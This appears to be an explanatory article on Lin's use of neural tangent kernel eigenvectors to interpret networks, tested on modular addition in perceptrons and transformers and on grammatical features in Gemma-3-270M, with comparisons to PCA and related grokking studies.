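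Lin looks at the largest eigenvalues because a few of them often dominate. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) found that the twentieth eigenvalue of one network's kernel fell from 1.5% to 0.2% of the largest during 2,000 training steps. The kernel had stretched along a few directions that correlated strongly with the classes. Lin reasons that if kernel regression describes the network, a version with only the top eigenvectors should too. Without a ridge parameter, this holds only if most of the target lies along those eigenvectors, because the full regression fits the part of the target along every eigenvector, whatever its eigenvalue.

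A large eigenvalue may also reflect what is common in the data instead of what the task requires. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the initial kernel to study image sets with misleading clues. In one set, a small patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the training digits from 0 to 4 but only 5% of those from 5 to 9. The top features responded to the patch in this set, and to the background in pictures of birds. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found that top eigenvectors tend to correspond to robust image features, which tiny changes to an image do not easily disturb.

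The first version of Lin's paper included an experiment on a network that compresses 50 artificial features into fewer hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. The kernel had a block of exactly 50 large eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one. But this match required changing how strongly the kernel weighted less important features. With the weighting that follows from the loss, the top eigenvectors matched mainly the more important features. Each feature was also one of the network's outputs, so a kernel that merely kept the outputs separate could produce a similar block.

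### How a perceptron adds

Modular addition is a better test because researchers know the algorithm. Lin trained a perceptron with 512 hidden neurons to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 29. The input has 58 entries, all 0 except for a 1 that marks $a$ and a 1 that marks $b$. The activation function is $x^2$, and the network has no biases. Lin used 70% of the 841 possible pairs for training.

Gromov (2023) had found a formula for the trained weights. Each hidden neuron computes a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ with the same frequency, and squares the sum. With $\omega = 2\pi k/29$ for a whole number $k$, the square contains

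$$2\cos(\omega a+\varphi_1)\cos(\omega b+\varphi_2) = \cos\big(\omega(a+b)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2\big) + \cos\big(\omega(a-b)+\varphi_1-\varphi_2\big).$$

The square thus turns waves in the separate inputs into waves in their sum and difference. The output weights for a candidate answer $q$ are also waves, with phase $\varphi_1+\varphi_2$. When the network adds up many neurons with different phases, most terms cancel and the remaining ones are proportional to

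$$\sum_{k=1}^{14}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{29}\,(a+b-q)\Big).$$

This equals 14 if $q$ is the correct answer and $-1/2$ for every other $q$.

### The two blocks of 56

After training, the perceptron's kernel had two blocks of 56 large eigenvalues each. The eigenvectors in the first block matched waves in $a$ and waves in $b$, and those in the second matched waves in $a+b$ and waves in $a-b$. Each of these four families has 28 members, a cosine and a sine for each of 14 frequencies. The overlap was 27.54 out of 28 for the first block and 26.53 for the second, compared with about 1.8 for random controls and about 1.9 ($28\times56/841$) expected by chance. Networks trained with the primes 19, 23 and 31 also had two blocks of the expected sizes.

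The first block is already there at initialization. Lin traces it to a factor in the first layer's kernel, the inner product of the two inputs. This product is 2 if the pairs are identical, 1 if they share only $a$ or only $b$, and 0 if they share neither. Averaging over random weights makes the kernel for one output proportional to the square of this product, so its entries are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 0. The eigenvalues of that average kernel are easy to work out:

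| Functions of the input pair | Number | Relative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Depends on $a$ alone or $b$ alone, with average zero | 56 | 31 |
| All others | 784 | 2 |

Random-network theory can therefore predict the first block from the architecture and the inputs. The block provides little information about learning, since a network that had never learned to add would also pass this part of the test. The waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$ are among 784 functions with the same eigenvalue, and the average kernel does not distinguish them from the rest.

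Training separates these waves from the rest. In Lin's main run, test accuracy rose suddenly around epoch 90, long after the network had fitted its training data, and the second block appeared at the same time. Its eigenvectors aligned with the waves more gradually, both before and after the jump in accuracy. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) found a similar order of events in two-layer networks, whose kernels barely changed until the networks had fitted the training data, then changed drastically.

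The evidence that the network uses waves comes from the weights, because the high overlaps alone do not show it. Because $a$ takes only 29 values, 28 waves can be combined to make any function of $a$ with average zero. An overlap of 28 would mean that the block contains all such functions, whatever their shape. Lin also rotates the eigenvectors within a block to make them as smooth as possible along each input, which matches them to individual waves. On a circle of 29 numbers, this procedure would produce waves from any block that contained all these functions.

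The second block is more informative about how this network computes its answer. Functions of $a+b$ could appear in the kernel simply because the correct answer depends on $a+b$. The answer does not depend on $a-b$, and waves in $a-b$ appear as a by-product of squaring.

### A transformer that uses a few frequencies

A transformer trained on the same kind of task typically uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measured how concentrated these frequencies are by analyzing the weights that represent each number. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the total in one transformer and about 75% in perceptrons.

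This makes the transformer a stricter test, because the top eigenvectors have to match particular waves. Lin's main one-layer transformer used two frequencies, which gives four waves in the sum. Lin calculated a separate kernel for each weight matrix. For the last matrix, which produces the outputs, the top five eigenvectors had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with those waves. The remaining dimension probably holds the constant function. The next four had an overlap of 3.92 with waves in the separate inputs.

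Lin then trained four more transformers with different seeds for a fixed 4,000 epochs. Those that added more accurately also had a closer match in the last matrix:

| Test accuracy | Frequencies used | Overlap with waves in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.94 out of 4 |
| 96.9% | 4 | 6.41 out of 8 |
| 91.9% | 3 | 4.26 out of 6 |
| 67.0% | 4 | 4.36 out of 8 |

Four networks are too few to establish a relationship, but the pattern is what one would expect if the kernel tracks how far a network has progressed towards the general solution.

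It is less clear that the kernel adds anything to a simpler method. Lin shows that the kernel of the last matrix for one output is just the inner product of the activations that enter it,

$$K(x,x') = r(x)\cdot r(x').$$

Its eigenvectors are therefore those that principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, would find in those activations without subtracting their mean. The same is true of the kernel of the matrix that ends the perceptron block, apart from a fixed factor. Only the kernels of earlier matrices combine activations with gradients that depend on the input.

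### Grammar in a small language model

Lin's third test used Gemma-3-270M, an 18-layer language model. Its features are not known in advance, so Lin used grammatical labels from a separate program. The inputs were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. There were 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech, chosen so that both the actual next word and the model's prediction belonged to that part of speech. Six further labels described properties of the predicted word, such as past tense or plural.

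At each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors for the last weight matrix in the perceptron block and, for comparison, the top 25 PCA directions of the activations at the end of the layer. For each label, Lin used half the passages to choose the best direction from all the layers and the other half to score it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the label ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

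| Label of the next word | Best eNTK eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |

The eNTK scored higher on 13 of the 14 labels, by about 0.03 on average. A part of speech has only about 64 examples in the test half, so a score of 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and no single row is decisive. Repeating the comparison with three other random selections of passages gives more convincing evidence. PCA won on none, three and two of the labels in those repetitions. Over all four selections, the eNTK won 49 of 55 comparisons, though many of these are not independent because the labels overlap.

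The improvement could come from the gradients or from the choice of activations. The eNTK for this matrix combines gradients with the activations inside the perceptron block, while the PCA used activations at the end of the layer. Running PCA on the activations inside the block would separate the two explanations.

The best-scoring eigenvector may also represent something simpler than grammar. Lin lists the 20 passages that most strongly activate an "infinitive verb" eigenvector in layer 16. Most end in "to", as in "started to" or "wanted to", and the rest mostly end in words such as "didn't" or "can". An eigenvector that detected these endings would score nearly as well as one that represented the verb that follows.

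Lin also needed the labels to choose among 450 candidate directions. Without them, a researcher would have to read the top passages for each eigenvector and guess what they have in common. The order of the eigenvalues may not help much with this search. In their scale-aware interpretability proposal, Greenspan and colleagues, including Lin, warn that a language model's hierarchy of features need not match the order of its kernel's eigenvalues.

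### Changing the kernel or the weights

Lin describes the published results as correlational, because the paper does not show that changing an eigenvector's direction changes what the model does. A later update from Lin's research group, *PIRAMID progress and plans*, reports a first test of this on modular addition. Each eigenvector $u$ of the kernel corresponds to a direction $J^{\mathsf T}u$ in the space of weights. The researchers ablated the weight directions that correspond to waves in the sum. The update reports that accuracy fell much more than after a random ablation of the same size, but it gives no figures.

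These directions do seem causally relevant, as the researchers conclude, but ablating random directions is a weak control. If the weights move a small distance $\epsilon$ along the direction of an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the outputs change by $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\epsilon$. Directions with large eigenvalues therefore affect the outputs more than random ones in any network, whether or not they represent a feature. A stronger test would compare directions with similar eigenvalues and check whether each ablation damages only the computation its feature is supposed to support.

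Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) offer independent evidence in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that the kernel matters during training. They studied addition modulo 97 and averaged the kernel over examples with the same answer. The averaged kernel's leading eigenvectors developed into waves and kept sharpening after the network had fitted its training data.

Their explanation relies on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The penalty prevents a perfect fit. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the fraction of a target component that remains unlearned after the first stage of training is

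$$\frac{2\lambda_W}{\Lambda + 2\lambda_W},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the component's kernel eigenvalue and $\lambda_W$ is the suitably scaled strength of the penalty. This fraction is 10% when $\Lambda = 18\lambda_W$ and 50% when $\Lambda = 2\lambda_W$. The remaining error continues to change the kernel and can strengthen it along the waves that the task needs. Whether it does depends on the sign of a coupling, which Pracher and colleagues assume to be positive because that agrees with their measurements.

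They also tested whether changing the kernel earlier would make networks generalize sooner. They trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair sharing the same data and initial weights. For the first 3,000 training steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards the kernel of a trained network. Those networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. This shows that changing the kernel can affect what a network learns later. But the penalty acted on the whole kernel and could have changed other parts of training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one eigenvector.

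Lin did not compare the eNTK with sparse autoencoders on Gemma because the passages contain only about 65,000 tokens, probably too few to train an autoencoder. A method that works with so little data would be useful, but the group still lists the comparison on larger models and datasets as future work.
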